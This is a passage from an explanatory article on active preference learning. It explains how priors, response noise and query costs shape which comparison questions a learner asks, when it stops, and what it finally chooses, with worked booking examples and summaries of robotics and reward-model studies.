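# Priors and query costs in active preference learning: what they change and how robust the results are

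## How does a learner choose its questions, and where do the prior and the cost enter?

Active preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system (the "learner") finds out what a person (the "user") wants by asking questions ("queries"), choosing each one based on the answers so far. Usually the user compares two things, such as two ways for a robot arm to reach across a table, two flights, or two drafts of a letter. From the answers, the learner infers a numerical description of the user's preferences, which it then uses to act or to recommend something.

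The choice of query matters because each answer reveals little. A comparison of two options yields at most one bit, the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, according to *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), which presents a software library for robots that learn this way. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) calls the method very inefficient because it uses binary answers to learn something continuous with many dimensions. People also tire of questions. So before the first query the designer supplies a prior, a probability distribution over what the user may want, and a query cost, a penalty the learner assigns to each question.

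The approach comes from medical decision analysis. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, treated a patient's utilities (numbers for how good or bad each outcome would be for her) as random quantities with a known prior, and at each step asked the question with the highest expected benefit to the final decision. They estimated and tested the prior on the utilities of 51 pregnant women who were considering prenatal tests. In a model with 108 outcomes, their program needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, under the looser of two stopping thresholds. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, put an explicit cost on each question, allowed for wrong answers, and treated the whole interview as one planning problem. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active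 Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, applied active querying to robots. Their learner generates the pairs of motions it asks about, in a driving simulator, and tries to learn the user's whole reward function, whereas the medical program needed to learn only enough about the patient's utilities to pick a test.

### The querying loop

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, use the example of a self-driving car that must learn how fast its owner likes to merge into traffic. The car starts from a prior, here one that makes every speed between 20 and 30 miles per hour equally likely. It scores each possible query based on how probable each answer is and how much it would learn from that answer. The formula for this score is called the acquisition rule. The car then subtracts the query's cost from its score. If even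 the best query has a negative result, the car stops asking and acts on its current beliefs. Otherwise it asks that query, the user answers, and the car uses Bayes' rule to update the prior to a posterior, which becomes the prior for the next round.

This loop considers one query at a time. A better learner would plan the whole interview, with a different follow-up for every possible answer, but finding the best such plan is NP-hard and, in practice, infeasible for all but tiny problems. How much worse it is to choose one query at a time is less certain than it once seemed. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) offered a proof that asking the most informative query each time comes close to the most informative sequence. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a query adds less the more queries the learner has already asked. In the 2020 paper, Bıyık and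 colleagues wrote that the measure of informativeness has this property only in its ordinary form, not in the adaptive form needed when each query depends on earlier answers, so they claim no guarantee. The practical case for choosing one query at a time is that it has worked well in simulation.

### Reward, answers and belief

Most of this work assumes that the reward, the number saying how much the user likes an outcome, is a weighted sum:

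R(ξ) = w·φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + w_dφ_d(ξ)

Here ξ is an outcome, which in robotics is a trajectory (the sequence of states and actions that makes up a motion). The features φ(ξ) are d measurable facts about the outcome, such as speed or distance from obstacles. The reward weights w measure how much the user cares about each feature, with negative weights for things the user dislikes. The designer fixes the features in advance, so the learner can only estimate w and cannot learn a preference that no feature measures.

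Suppose the query offers outcomes A and B. Only the difference between their features, ψ = φ(A) − φ(B), bears on the answer. A user who never erred would choose A whenever w·ψ is above zero. Each answer would then cut the space of possible weights in two and rule out one side, the "half-space" reading that Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* teaches. Real users do err, most of all between options they like about equally. The learner needs a response model, which gives the probability of each answer for any given weights, and the usual one is logistic:

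P(user chooses A | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·ψ))

Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model. When the two options are equally good, the reward difference w·ψ is zero and the formula gives a probability of 0.5. A difference of 1 gives 0.73, a difference of 2 gives 0.88, and the probability approaches 1 as the difference grows.

Bayes' rule combines the two ingredients:

p(w | answer) = P(answer | w) · p(w) / P(answer)

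The prior is p(w), and the posterior is p(w | answer). The denominator, P(answer), is the probability of that answer averaged over all weight vectors, each counted in proportion to p(w). With more than a few features, learners can't compute these averages exactly, so they estimate them from a random sample of weight vectors drawn from the current distribution. The experiments in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) used 1,000 vectors.

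*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) restricts the prior to weight vectors of length at most one, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the user's true preferences unchanged. This reasoning holds for a user who never errs. Under the logistic model, however, the length of w also determines how consistently the user answers, so doubling it raises the 0.73 above to 0.88. Limiting the length therefore also limits how reliable the learner can believe the user to be, even if the designer meant the prior to describe only the user's tastes.

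### Three acquisition rules

**Volume removal** is the rule that Sadigh and colleagues used. Think of the learner's current distribution as sand of total weight one, spread over the possible values of w. When an answer arrives, multiply the sand at each w by the probability that a user with those weights would have given that answer, and do not top it up afterwards. The sand that has gone is the volume removed. Since the learner cannot know which answer will come, Bıyık and Sadigh score a query by the worse case:

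min { E[1 − P(A | w)], E[1 − P(B | w)] }

where E is the average over the current distribution and P(A | w) is the probability that the user picks A. Each term is simply the predicted probability of the opposite answer. The score is thus the smaller of the two predicted probabilities, and it peaks when the learner expects A and B equally often. Later papers average over the two answers where this version takes the minimum, but for a choice between two options both versions rank queries in the same order. What the rule optimises is unpredictability, whatever its source; a query whose two options are identical gets full marks.

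**Information gain** is the expected fall in the learner's uncertainty about w, with uncertainty measured as entropy, H, in bits. Entropy is zero when one value is certain and grows as the probability spreads out. The definition has two equivalent forms:

I(w; answer) = H(w) − E[H(w | answer)] = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

The left side is the uncertainty about w before the answer minus the expected uncertainty after it. The right side is easier to compute and explains more. Its first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the user will say. The second term, which is subtracted, is the uncertainty that would remain even if the learner knew w exactly, due to the user's own inconsistency. A query scores well if the learner cannot predict the answer but the user can give it with confidence. In the simulations and user studies of Bıyık and colleagues in 2019, the learner learned faster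 with this rule than with volume removal, and participants found the questions easier.

**Value of information** ignores w as such and asks what an answer would do for the decision. In the form that Boutilier gives, it is

VOI = Σ P(answer) · U*(answer) − U*(now)

where the sum runs over the possible answers, U*(now) is the expected utility of the best decision on present beliefs, and U*(answer) is the expected utility of the best decision once that answer is in. The result has the units of utility, which could be money, minutes or points on a health scale. It is never negative, because a learner can always disregard an answer. It is exactly zero when the learner would make the same decision whatever the user said.

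This rule ties the choice of question closely to the decision. In the medical work, Chajewska and colleagues asked users to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble on the best and worst outcomes, and the program could set the odds of the gamble anywhere between 0 and 1. They proved that, when utilities are independent of one another, the most valuable odds always lie at a point where two courses of action tie for best, so the program can skip all other odds.

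The choice between the rules depends on what the learner has to do afterwards. A household robot that will work in many kitchens has some use for every part of w, so information gain suits it because it counts progress on all of w. A program that will make only one recommendation needs just the part of w that separates the leading options. The library of Bıyık and colleagues also includes rules with intermediate aims. One of them scores pairs of weight vectors by regret, the reward lost by acting on one when the other is true. This rule is meant to find the best behaviour without learning the full reward function, and Bıyık and colleagues say it needs less data for that narrower goal.

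### The booking example

Suppose a learner has to book a trip for a user who cares about either time, in which case the fast ticket is right, or money, in which case the cheap one is. The prior probability that the user cares about time is p. A right booking is worth 10 and a wrong one 0. The learner may ask "time or money?", and the user answers correctly with probability 0.9.

In the notation above, the fast ticket has features (1, 0), the cheap one has (0, 1), and w is either (10, 0) or (0, 10). If the logistic formula used the reward difference of 10 directly, the user would almost never answer wrongly. Bıyık and colleagues mention the standard remedy in *Asking Easy Questions*, a factor β that multiplies the rewards inside the response model. This lets the example set how reliably the user answers separately from how much the user cares about the booking. An accuracy of 0.9 corresponds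 to a β of about 0.22.

Without a question, the learner books whatever is more probable and expects 10·max(p, 1−p). Now let it ask. The answer "time" is nine times as probable from a user who cares about time as from one who does not, so it multiplies the odds p/(1−p) by nine, and "money" divides them by nine. If p lies between 0.1 and 0.9, the odds lie between 1 to 9 and 9 to 1, and a single answer is enough to carry them to whichever side it favours. The learner will follow the answer whatever it is, will be right nine times in ten, and expects 9. Hence, for p between 0.1 and 0.9,

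VOI = 9 − 10·max(p, 1−p)

This value is 4 at p = 0.5 and falls linearly to zero at p = 0.1 and p = 0.9. When p is below 0.1 or above 0.9, no single answer can change the booking, so the value stays at zero.

Suppose a question costs 0.5 and the learner follows a one-step rule, which compares only the next query's benefit with its cost. The learner asks when 9 − 10·max(p, 1−p) is greater than 0.5, which means when p is between 0.15 and 0.85, and otherwise books at once. For a general cost c, the range runs from 0.1 + c/10 to 0.9 − c/10. Doubling the cost to 1 therefore shrinks it to between 0.2 and 0.8, and at a cost of 4 or more the learner never asks.

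The three rules score the same question as follows.

| Prior probability of "time" (p) | Predicted chance that the user says "time" | Belief in "time" after the answer "money" | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 4.0 |
| 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 2.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 1.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.0 |
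| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.0 |

In the row for p = 0.9, the learner expects to hear "time" with probability 0.9·0.9 + 0.1·0.1 = 0.82. The entropy of an 82–18 split is 0.68 bits, of which 0.47 come from the user's own unreliability, a 90–10 split. The information gain is the difference, about 0.21 bits, or two fifths of what the question yields at p = 0.5. Yet the one-step value of information is zero, because neither answer gives the learner a reason to change the booking. The answer "time" raises its belief to 0.99, and the answer "money" lowers it to exactly 0.5, where the fast ticket is still as good as the cheap one. The information could improve the booking only if a further question followed, which a one-step rule does not consider.

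### Where the prior and the cost enter

The learner uses its prior to predict answers, rank queries, decide when to stop and make the final choice. The 0.82 above comes from applying the response model to p, so a learner with a different p predicts different answers from the same user. All three acquisition rules take this prediction as an input, so the prior also affects how queries are ranked. Suppose the booking learner can also ask about window or aisle seats, with the same accuracy of 0.9. If its prior is even on time against money and 95 per cent sure of a window seat, the information gain is 0.53 bits for the ticket question and 0.12 for the seat question, so the learner asks about the ticket. With the two priors swapped, it would ask the same user about the seat.

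A small change in the prior can have its most abrupt effect on whether the learner stops asking. At a cost of 0.5, a learner with p = 0.84 asks and a learner with p = 0.86 does not. The learner that doesn't ask never receives the answer that might have corrected it, so a wrong prior can do lasting damage. The prior also affects the final choice after the user has answered. At p = 0.95, a learner that asks and hears "money" still assigns "time" a probability of 0.68 and books the fast ticket, against the user's stated wish. This is the correct decision if the prior is accurate, because a "money" answer is then more often a slip than a true report, but a wrong prior can make the learner override a true answer.

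The cost enters at two of these points, ranking and stopping. Boutilier and the 2020 algorithm of Bıyık and colleagues both let the cost vary from query to query, to reflect the time or mental effort an answer takes. A varying cost can rank a moderately useful, low-cost question above a better one that takes more effort. If every question costs the same, subtracting the cost doesn't change the ranking, only when the learner stops. The cost also has to be in the same units as the score. With a cost of 0.5, a learner that uses value of information asks if p is between 0.15 and 0.85. For a learner that uses information gain, the same 0.5 means half a bit, and it asks only if p is between about 0.37 and 0.63.

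Once the learner has finished asking questions, their cost does not affect its final choice. Two learners that started from the same prior and received the same answers to the same queries will book the same ticket, even if their query costs differed.

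## How does the shape of the prior change what is asked?

The booking learner had only two kinds of user to tell apart. When the weights are continuous, the prior also has a shape. It can be wide for one weight and narrow for another, and weights can be correlated under it. Before the first answer, the learner can rank its queries only by this shape and the response model. The simplest example is a Gaussian prior, which extends the bell curve to several weights.

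### Information gain under a Gaussian prior

Let the prior have mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, whose diagonal holds the variance of each weight and whose other entries record how the weights vary together. The answer to a query depends on the scaled reward difference x = β·(w·ψ), where ψ is the feature difference between options A and B, and β sets how consistently the user answers. A weighted sum of Gaussian quantities is itself Gaussian, so x has mean zero and variance

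τ² = β² ψᵀΣψ

With a mean of zero, the learner expects A and B equally often, so the first term of the information gain, H(answer), is ln 2 nats, which is one bit. (A nat is the same unit with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) For the second term, which is subtracted, the entropy of a user's answer is close to ln 2 − x²/8 when x is small. Averaging x² over the prior gives τ², the two ln 2 terms cancel, and what remains is

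information gain ≈ τ²/8 nats ≈ 0.18 τ² bits

As τ grows, nearly indifferent users become rare, so the second term goes to zero and the gain approaches its upper limit of one bit. Numerical integration gives the gain for intermediate values of τ.

| τ | Information gain (bits) | How often the user picks the option they prefer, averaged over the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 60% |
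| 1 | 0.14 | 67% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 78% |
| 5 | 0.65 | 89% |
| 10 | 0.81 | 95% |

Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, proved a related result for a model that places users and items on the same map and assumes that a user prefers the nearer item. For queries with two equally likely answers, they derived a lower bound on information gain. The bound rises with the product of a noise constant (the counterpart of β) and the standard deviation of the learner's belief along the query's direction, and it too approaches one bit. This suggests choosing queries with even odds along the direction of greatest variance.

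A prior with a nonzero mean also affects which questions the learner asks. For small τ, the gain is about p(1−p)τ²/2 nats, where p is the probability of A at the mean. The gain at p = 0.9 is 36 per cent of its value at p = 0.5, so the learner tends not to ask questions when one answer is already much more likely.

### Where the questions go

Because τ² contains Σ, the learner asks about whatever the prior leaves uncertain. Suppose two weights have prior standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, β is 1, and each query offers two options that differ by 0.5 in a single feature. A question about the first weight gains 0.04 bits and one about the second gains 0.00045 bits. The ratio of these gains is close to the ratio of the variances, which is 100 to 1. It shrinks when the options differ more, because the gain saturates. With options that differ by 10, the two questions gain 0.81 and 0.14 bits, a ratio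 of about 6 to 1.

The units of the features matter for the same reason. If the designer switches distance from metres to centimetres, the distance part of ψ grows a hundredfold, and the learner favours questions about distance far more strongly unless the designer divides the distance weight's standard deviation by 100. Giving every weight the same standard deviation can therefore favour some features over others, depending on the units.

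Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use this mechanism deliberately. They start from a belief learned from demonstrations and sort the features into three groups. They keep the prior as it was on weights learned well from the demonstrations, flatten it on weights learned badly, and concentrate it near zero on the weights of features that a language model classifies as irrelevant to the task. The acquisition rule is ordinary information gain, which then selects questions about the weights with flat priors. The same mechanism would steer questions away from a feature that the language model had wrongly classified as irrelevant.

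### Prior width and answer noise

The response model depends on β and w only through their product βw. If the designer makes the prior ten times as wide and divides β by ten, τ stays the same for every query. The learner then makes the same predictions, selects the same queries and reaches the same posterior over βw. Comparisons alone cannot distinguish a user with strong preferences who answers carelessly from a user with mild preferences who answers carefully.

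The width of the prior is therefore also an assumption about answer noise, as the last column of the table shows. A designer who sets a standard deviation of 0.1 may mean only that tastes are moderate. But with β at 1 and feature differences of about 1, that setting also implies that users pick the option they prefer only 52 per cent of the time.

The way noise varies between queries can also change which questions the learner asks, even when the prior stays the same. Canal and colleagues list three possible forms for their noise constant. If it is the same for all pairs, items that lie far apart give larger gains, and the learner favours extreme comparisons. If it is divided by the distance between the items, distance drops out of τ and only direction counts. If it decays exponentially with distance, queries with even odds give the largest gains when the items are a moderate distance apart.

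Merker and colleagues give every feature its own β. When their robot tells the user which features to look at, it sets β to zero for all the others, so the answer can change only the weights of the named features. If the user takes other features into account anyway, the learner wrongly attributes their effect to the weights of the named ones.

This confounding affects value of information more than information gain, because value of information depends on w alone. In the booking example, doubling the worth of a right booking to 20 and halving β to 0.11 leaves every answer exactly as likely as before. But at p = 0.5, the value of asking rises from 4 to 8, so if a question costs 5, the learner asks it only after the change. The designer has to set the scale of w from another source, such as the cost of a wrong booking.

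When queries have a fixed cost, a narrow prior can keep the learner from asking any questions. Suppose the learner uses information gain, the query cost is 0.1 bits, and no query has a feature difference above 1. With β = 1 and a prior standard deviation of 1, the best question gains 0.14 bits, so the learner asks it. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the best question gains only 0.04 bits, so the learner asks nothing. Where the τ² approximation holds, halving the standard deviation has the same effect on stopping as quadrupling the cost.

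### Uniform, correlated and sparse priors

Robot learners often start from a uniform prior over the unit ball, the set of weight vectors of length at most one. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) adopts this limit "for uniqueness", but the ball contains both w and w/2, which rank all outcomes identically. The unit sphere, where every vector has length exactly one, removes this duplication by fixing the strength of the user's preferences in advance.

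Neither the ball prior nor the sphere prior favours any direction, so the learner begins with the queries whose features differ most. With d features, each weight has a variance of 1/(d+2) on the ball and 1/d on the sphere, so adding features lowers the information gained from each query and implies noisier answers, unless the feature differences also grow. For β = 1 and a feature difference of length 1, a query under the ball prior yields about 0.03 bits with 4 features and 0.01 bits with 15.

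A prior that spreads uncertainty evenly over many dimensions also makes learning slow. For a uniform prior on a d-dimensional cube, Canal and colleagues derived a lower bound on the mean squared error that holds for any choice of questions. After i questions, the bound is proportional to 2^(−2i/d), so reducing it to a quarter of its value takes d more questions.

Under a correlated Gaussian prior, some preferences are likely to occur together. Suppose the designer of a self-driving car believes that passengers who like high speed also like hard acceleration, with a correlation of 0.9 and standard deviations of 1. Comparing a fast, brisk ride with a slow, gentle one gives ψ = (1, 1) and ψᵀΣψ = 3.8. Comparing a fast, gentle ride with a slow, brisk one gives ψ = (1, −1) and ψᵀΣψ = 0.2. For small β, the gain from the first comparison is 19 times as large. If the correlation is real, the learner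 needs fewer questions, because each answer about speed is also evidence about acceleration. If a passenger likes speed but hates hard acceleration, the learner will take a long time to ask the question that would show it.

Sparse priors assume that most weights are exactly zero. The approximation 0.18τ² holds for any prior centred on zero, so when feature differences are small, a sparse prior and a Gaussian one with the same covariance rank the opening questions alike. Their rankings diverge when the differences are large. Suppose each of ten weights is zero with probability 0.9. However large the difference, a question about a single feature can gain at most 0.1 bits, because nine times in ten the user doesn't care about that feature and answers at random. A question that varies all ten features at once can gain up to 0.65 bits, since the chance that at least one of them matters is 1 −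 0.9¹⁰. A sparse prior therefore favours questions that bundle features early on, and narrower questions can follow. The prior that Merker and colleagues build has some of this effect, but it concentrates on features already judged irrelevant, whereas with a truly sparse prior the learner has to find out from the answers which features are irrelevant.

### Gaussian-process priors

All the priors so far describe weights in a sum, so the reward changes linearly with each feature. A Gaussian process puts the prior on the reward function itself. It treats the rewards of any set of outcomes as jointly Gaussian, and a kernel function sets how strongly the rewards of two outcomes are correlated. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) uses a kernel based on exp(−θD²), where D is the distance between two trajectories in feature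 space. It also fixes the reward at one reference point to zero, because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

The parameter θ sets the length scale, 1/√(2θ), which is roughly the distance beyond which knowing one trajectory's reward helps little in predicting another's. Away from the reference point, the prior variance of the reward difference between two trajectories a distance D apart is 2 − 2exp(−θD²). This variance grows with distance at first and levels off at 2, whereas under a linear prior it keeps growing. A linear learner therefore tends to ask about extreme trajectories, while a Gaussian-process learner gains little from comparing trajectories more than a few length scales apart.

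In their closed-form approximation, two trajectories with equal expected rewards gain

1 − √( π ln 2 · σ² / (π ln 2 · σ² + 2g) ) bits

where g is the variance of the reward difference and σ measures the answer noise. Only the ratio g/σ² matters, so the confounding of prior width with noise is present here as well. With σ = 1 and two trajectories one unit apart, the gain is 0.32 bits for θ = 1 and 0.08 bits for θ = 0.1. A short length scale makes nearby trajectories worth comparing but forces the learner to ask all over the feature space, since each answer informs it about only a small region. In the limit every item has its own independent score, as in *Active Sampling for Pairwise Comparisons via Approximate Message Passing* (2020), which gives each score a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5. Before the first answer, all pairs then have the same gain and the opening question is arbitrary.

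A learner that records how confident the user was in each answer still has to assume a noise level when it chooses the next question. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), which fits a Gaussian process to people's preferences among vibration patterns, scores queries with one fixed noise value because the user's confidence is not yet known.

Bıyık and colleagues compared linear and Gaussian-process priors with ten people who taught a robot arm a form of mini-golf. Each person assigned different scores to eight targets, and the robot could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. Under a linear reward, the best shot always lies at a corner of the robot's range, so the linear learner's questions covered only shots at the edge. After 15 questions with each method, the Gaussian-process learner correctly predicted 74 per cent of the answers to five test questions, against 62 per cent for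 the linear learner. On a nine-point scale, participants rated its final shot 6.9 and the linear learner's 3.4. The task suits the more flexible prior because the best shot can lie inside the range. The linear learner learned faster in simulations where the reward was truly linear, although the Gaussian-process learner eventually caught up.

### Neural reward models

Designers rarely write down a prior for a neural network with thousands of parameters or more. Instead, their method of representing uncertainty implies one. A common method is an ensemble, several networks trained on the same answers from different random starting points. The learner treats the reward as uncertain where the networks disagree. Before training, this disagreement comes entirely from the starting points, so the way the designer initialises the networks acts as the prior.

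*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for collecting comparisons to train language models, keeps a pretrained language model frozen and trains only an ensemble of small networks on top of it. The designer chooses a number that scales the spread of their predictions, much as one would widen or narrow an explicit prior. The spread of an ensemble's predictions may not track its errors. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested an ensemble of language reward models that differed in how their final layer was initialised. Choosing questions by the ensemble's uncertainty did no better than choosing at random, and the uncertainty correlated only weakly with the error. They suggest training several separate language models, which would make the ensemble more varied.

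PreferenceEKF, the method in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026), uses an explicit prior on a smaller space. It first trains a network on eight labelled comparisons and records how the parameters move. It extracts 200 directions from 200 points on this path, then lets the network change only along them. The prior over the 200 coordinates is Gaussian, with mean zero and variance 0.07. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for updating a Gaussian belief, revises the distribution. The subspace is itself a strong prior, because any reward function outside it has probability zero. Random directions can replace the learned ones, and in a test on one task they did as well or better once the subspace was large enough.

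The main experiment used 12 simulated control tasks, 60 queries per run and 12 runs per task with different random seeds. Simulated users gave the wrong answer roughly 5 to 15 per cent of the time. Zhou and Biyik scored each run by the area under its learning curve for predicting unseen answers, and compared queries chosen by information gain with random ones.

| Method | How it represents uncertainty | Gain from active over random questions | p-value |
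|---|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | Gaussian in a 200-dimensional subspace | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Ensemble | Five separately trained networks | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Dropout | One network with parts switched off at random | −0.02 | 0.825 |
| Laplace approximation | Gaussian around the trained network | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Last-layer sampling | Random samples of the final layer only | 0.03 | < 0.001 |

PreferenceEKF predicted answers better than the ensemble, by 0.05 with active questions, but choosing its questions actively barely helped. It was often well ahead of the other methods before the first chosen question, so much of its advantage seems to come from the subspace and the prior rather than the questions. With labels from real crowdworkers, active questions did not beat random ones for any of the methods, possibly because the workers disagreed with one another.

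Zhou and Biyik also varied the prior variance and the assumed noise in steps of about a factor of three, and found performance sensitive to both. With a wide prior and little assumed noise, the network overfitted, and its predictions improved for a few queries and then steadily got worse. With a narrow prior and a lot of assumed noise, it barely learned. The two settings have to match because the size of each Kalman update to the mean depends on the ratio of the prior variance to the noise variance. Multiplying all the variances by the same number leaves the update to the mean unchanged.

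### Uncertainty that does not affect behaviour

A prior can be wide on a weight that doesn't affect what the learner will do. Suppose the booking learner gives "time" a probability of 0.7 and is evenly split between window and aisle. The seat question has the higher information gain, at 0.53 bits against 0.46 for the question about time. But if the airline assigns the seats, the answer can't change the booking.

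Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, address this by scoring a query by how far it would bring the remaining candidate reward functions into agreement on behaviour. The designer supplies a function f(w, w′) that is high when two weight vectors lead to similar behaviour. The score of a query is

Σ E[ P(answer | w) · P(answer | w′) · f(w, w′) ] / P(answer)

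where the sum runs over the possible answers, and E averages over pairs w, w′ drawn independently from the current belief. Weighting each pair by the probability of the answer has the same effect as drawing it from the posterior, so the learner needs only one set of samples per question. The score is the agreement it can expect after hearing the reply. Information gain is the special case in which f is the log of the posterior probability of w.

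Ellis and colleagues tried three measures for f. One compares the choices that two reward functions predict, and another compares how strongly they favour the same trajectories. The third, EPIC distance, ignores changes to a reward function that don't affect the best behaviour. With all three, f can be defined for the setting where the learner will be used, even if the questions come from a different setting.

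They tested the rule in three cases where those settings differ: synthetic data with 15 features, a feeding robot that learned with one arm and would work with another, and Reddit comments, where the learner asked about veterinary posts and had to judge philosophy posts. With simulated users, the new rule beat information gain in all three. However, choosing f to match the measure of success did not always give the best result. On the Reddit data, the version built to predict choices also did best on the measure of trajectory preferences.

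Other rules are also based on more than the weights. *LLM-Assisted Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026) scores a comparison by how much it is expected to reduce uncertainty across a fixed reference set of points, ignoring any shift that raises or lowers all of them equally. In a simulation in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), reaching a 10 per cent error in predicted preferences took 958 questions when they were chosen at random, 563 when they were chosen by information gain, and 413 when they were chosen by a rule called Boundary Lookahead.

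Under a behavioural rule, the choice of questions depends less on how the designer parameterised the reward. A wide prior on an irrelevant weight no longer leads to questions about that weight, and splitting one preference into several weights doesn't make it count for more. Information gain already ignores differences between weight vectors that no available question could reveal. The behavioural rule also ignores those that questions could reveal but that would not matter in use.

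Measuring agreement with f does not remove the dependence on the prior, because the pairs w, w′ are drawn from the current belief. In the booking example, let f be 1 when two draws call for the same ticket and 0 otherwise. Before any question, the expected agreement is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.905 at p = 0.95. In the second case the learner expects to gain little from asking, even if the actual user cares only about money.

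## Where does a prior come from, and does an informed one help?

A booking service might set its prior probability that a customer cares about time at 0.95 because 95 of its last 100 customers did. The learner would then book the fast ticket for everyone without asking. It would be right 95 times in 100, which is more often than if it asked one question and followed the answer. But it would book the wrong ticket for every customer who cared about money.

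A prior based on evidence about users in this way is an informed prior. The evidence can also come from the user's own demonstrations, a reward function written by a designer, or a language model, and each source introduces its own errors.

### Earlier users

Chajewska and colleagues built the prior for their medical program from utilities that an earlier study had collected from pregnant women. To test the prior, they split the 51 women into five groups, fitted it to four groups and tried it on the fifth. They used an uncorrelated Gaussian, with a separate mean and variance for each utility, because they had too little data for anything richer. A full covariance matrix for 108 outcomes has 5,886 distinct entries, and each prior was fitted to data from only about 41 women. With no correlations in the prior, an answer about one outcome doesn't change the program's estimates for the others,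 although Chajewska and colleagues thought a woman's utilities for different outcomes involving Down's syndrome were likely to be correlated.

A population prior still improves on the clinical practice of applying one "universal" utility function to every patient, which led clinics to recommend testing to all women over 35. The prior includes the differences between patients as well as their average. In the tests it was broad enough that the program usually overestimated the utility it would lose by stopping, so the program tended to ask too many questions rather than too few. Under the looser stopping threshold, the average loss was between 0.01 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the worst was 0.28.

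The main risk is that a new user differs from the earlier ones. Practitioners had noticed, for example, that women who knew a child with Down's syndrome tended to rate such outcomes lower. With more data, a mixture of Gaussians could represent distinct groups of patients. Measurement also introduces error, because the utility a person reports depends partly on the order in which the interviewer tries different odds. A prior fitted to such reports inherits this bias.

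### Demonstrations

A robot can instead learn its prior from the person it will question. In DemPref, the algorithm of Bıyık and colleagues, the user first demonstrates the task, and the learner computes

p₀(w) ∝ p(w) · exp(β_D w·Φ)

Here p(w) is a uniform distribution over the unit ball, Φ is the sum of the features of all demonstrated trajectories, and β_D sets how strongly the demonstrations affect the learner's belief. The exponent is largest for weights that point in the same direction as Φ, so the belief shifts towards weights that favour features common in the demonstrations. The formula is a simplification because a full likelihood would divide by a sum over all the trajectories the user could have shown, and that sum depends on w. Without it, the learner infers that the user likes a feature that is high in every possible trajectory.

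In simulation, one demonstration and 10 queries aligned the learner's weights with the true ones about as well as 30 queries alone in a driving task, 35 in a lunar-landing task and 20 in a task with a Fetch robot arm. Three demonstrations helped more than one in the landing task and early in the driving task. On the robot arm, three did worse than one but better than none. Bıyık and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are harder to produce for the arm, so adding more of them concentrated the prior further from the true weights. The formula does not prevent this, because its exponent grows with each similar demonstration, good or bad.

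Real demonstrations have further problems. People struggle to steer robot arms, and Bıyık and colleagues cite evidence that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do themselves. They also ran a study in which 15 people trained a physical robot arm in two ways, with five demonstrations alone and with one demonstration followed by 15 queries. Participants judged that the second method produced the better robot. After training on demonstrations alone, the robot often did not try to reach its goal. In several of these cases, it had given too much weight to avoiding an obstacle, which was closer to the robot in the test than in training.

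### Why passive data should come first

Bıyık and colleagues also argue that the learner should collect demonstrations before it asks anything. Let D be the demonstrations, q* the answer to the question the learner would choose after seeing them, and q̃ the answer to the question it would choose before. Then

I(w; D, q*) = I(w; D) + I(w; q* | D) ≥ I(w; D) + I(w; q̃ | D) = I(w; q̃, D)

The two equalities follow from the chain rule for information. The learner doesn't influence what the user demonstrates, so the information from the demonstrations and the answers can be added in either order. The inequality holds because q* answers the most informative question given D, so the question that q̃ answers can be at most as informative.

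The booking example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the learner is evenly split on both the ticket and the seat, and the passive data are a purchase record that shows with 95 per cent reliability whether the user cares about time or money. The record provides 0.71 bits. A learner that reads the record first will then ask about the seat, which adds 0.53 bits for a total of 1.24. A learner that asks first has no reason to prefer either question. If it happens to ask about the ticket, the answer and the record largely duplicate each other, and the total is 0.83 bits.

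The proof is sound for a single question but incomplete for a series, because questions chosen one at a time need not form the best series. The theorem also measures information under the learner's own model of demonstrations. If that model is wrong, the measured gain can be large while the learner becomes confident in the wrong reward function. In simulations with 100 random reward functions per task, putting the demonstration first gave consistently better results, but the differences were small. The demonstration was always the best trajectory in a large set, with no human error, so the simulations did not test what happens when a misleading demonstration influences the first questions.

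### A designer's draft reward function

Designers often write a reward function by trial and error, adjusting it until the system behaves well in training. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who programs an assistant to buy flights. She penalises price, sees the assistant pick a cheap flight with a layover, adds a penalty for stops, and is satisfied when it picks the right flight. She has forgotten that she also dislikes overnight flights. This makes no difference in training, but the assistant later buys an overnight flight.

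An earlier method, inverse reward design, treats such a draft as evidence about the true reward function r:

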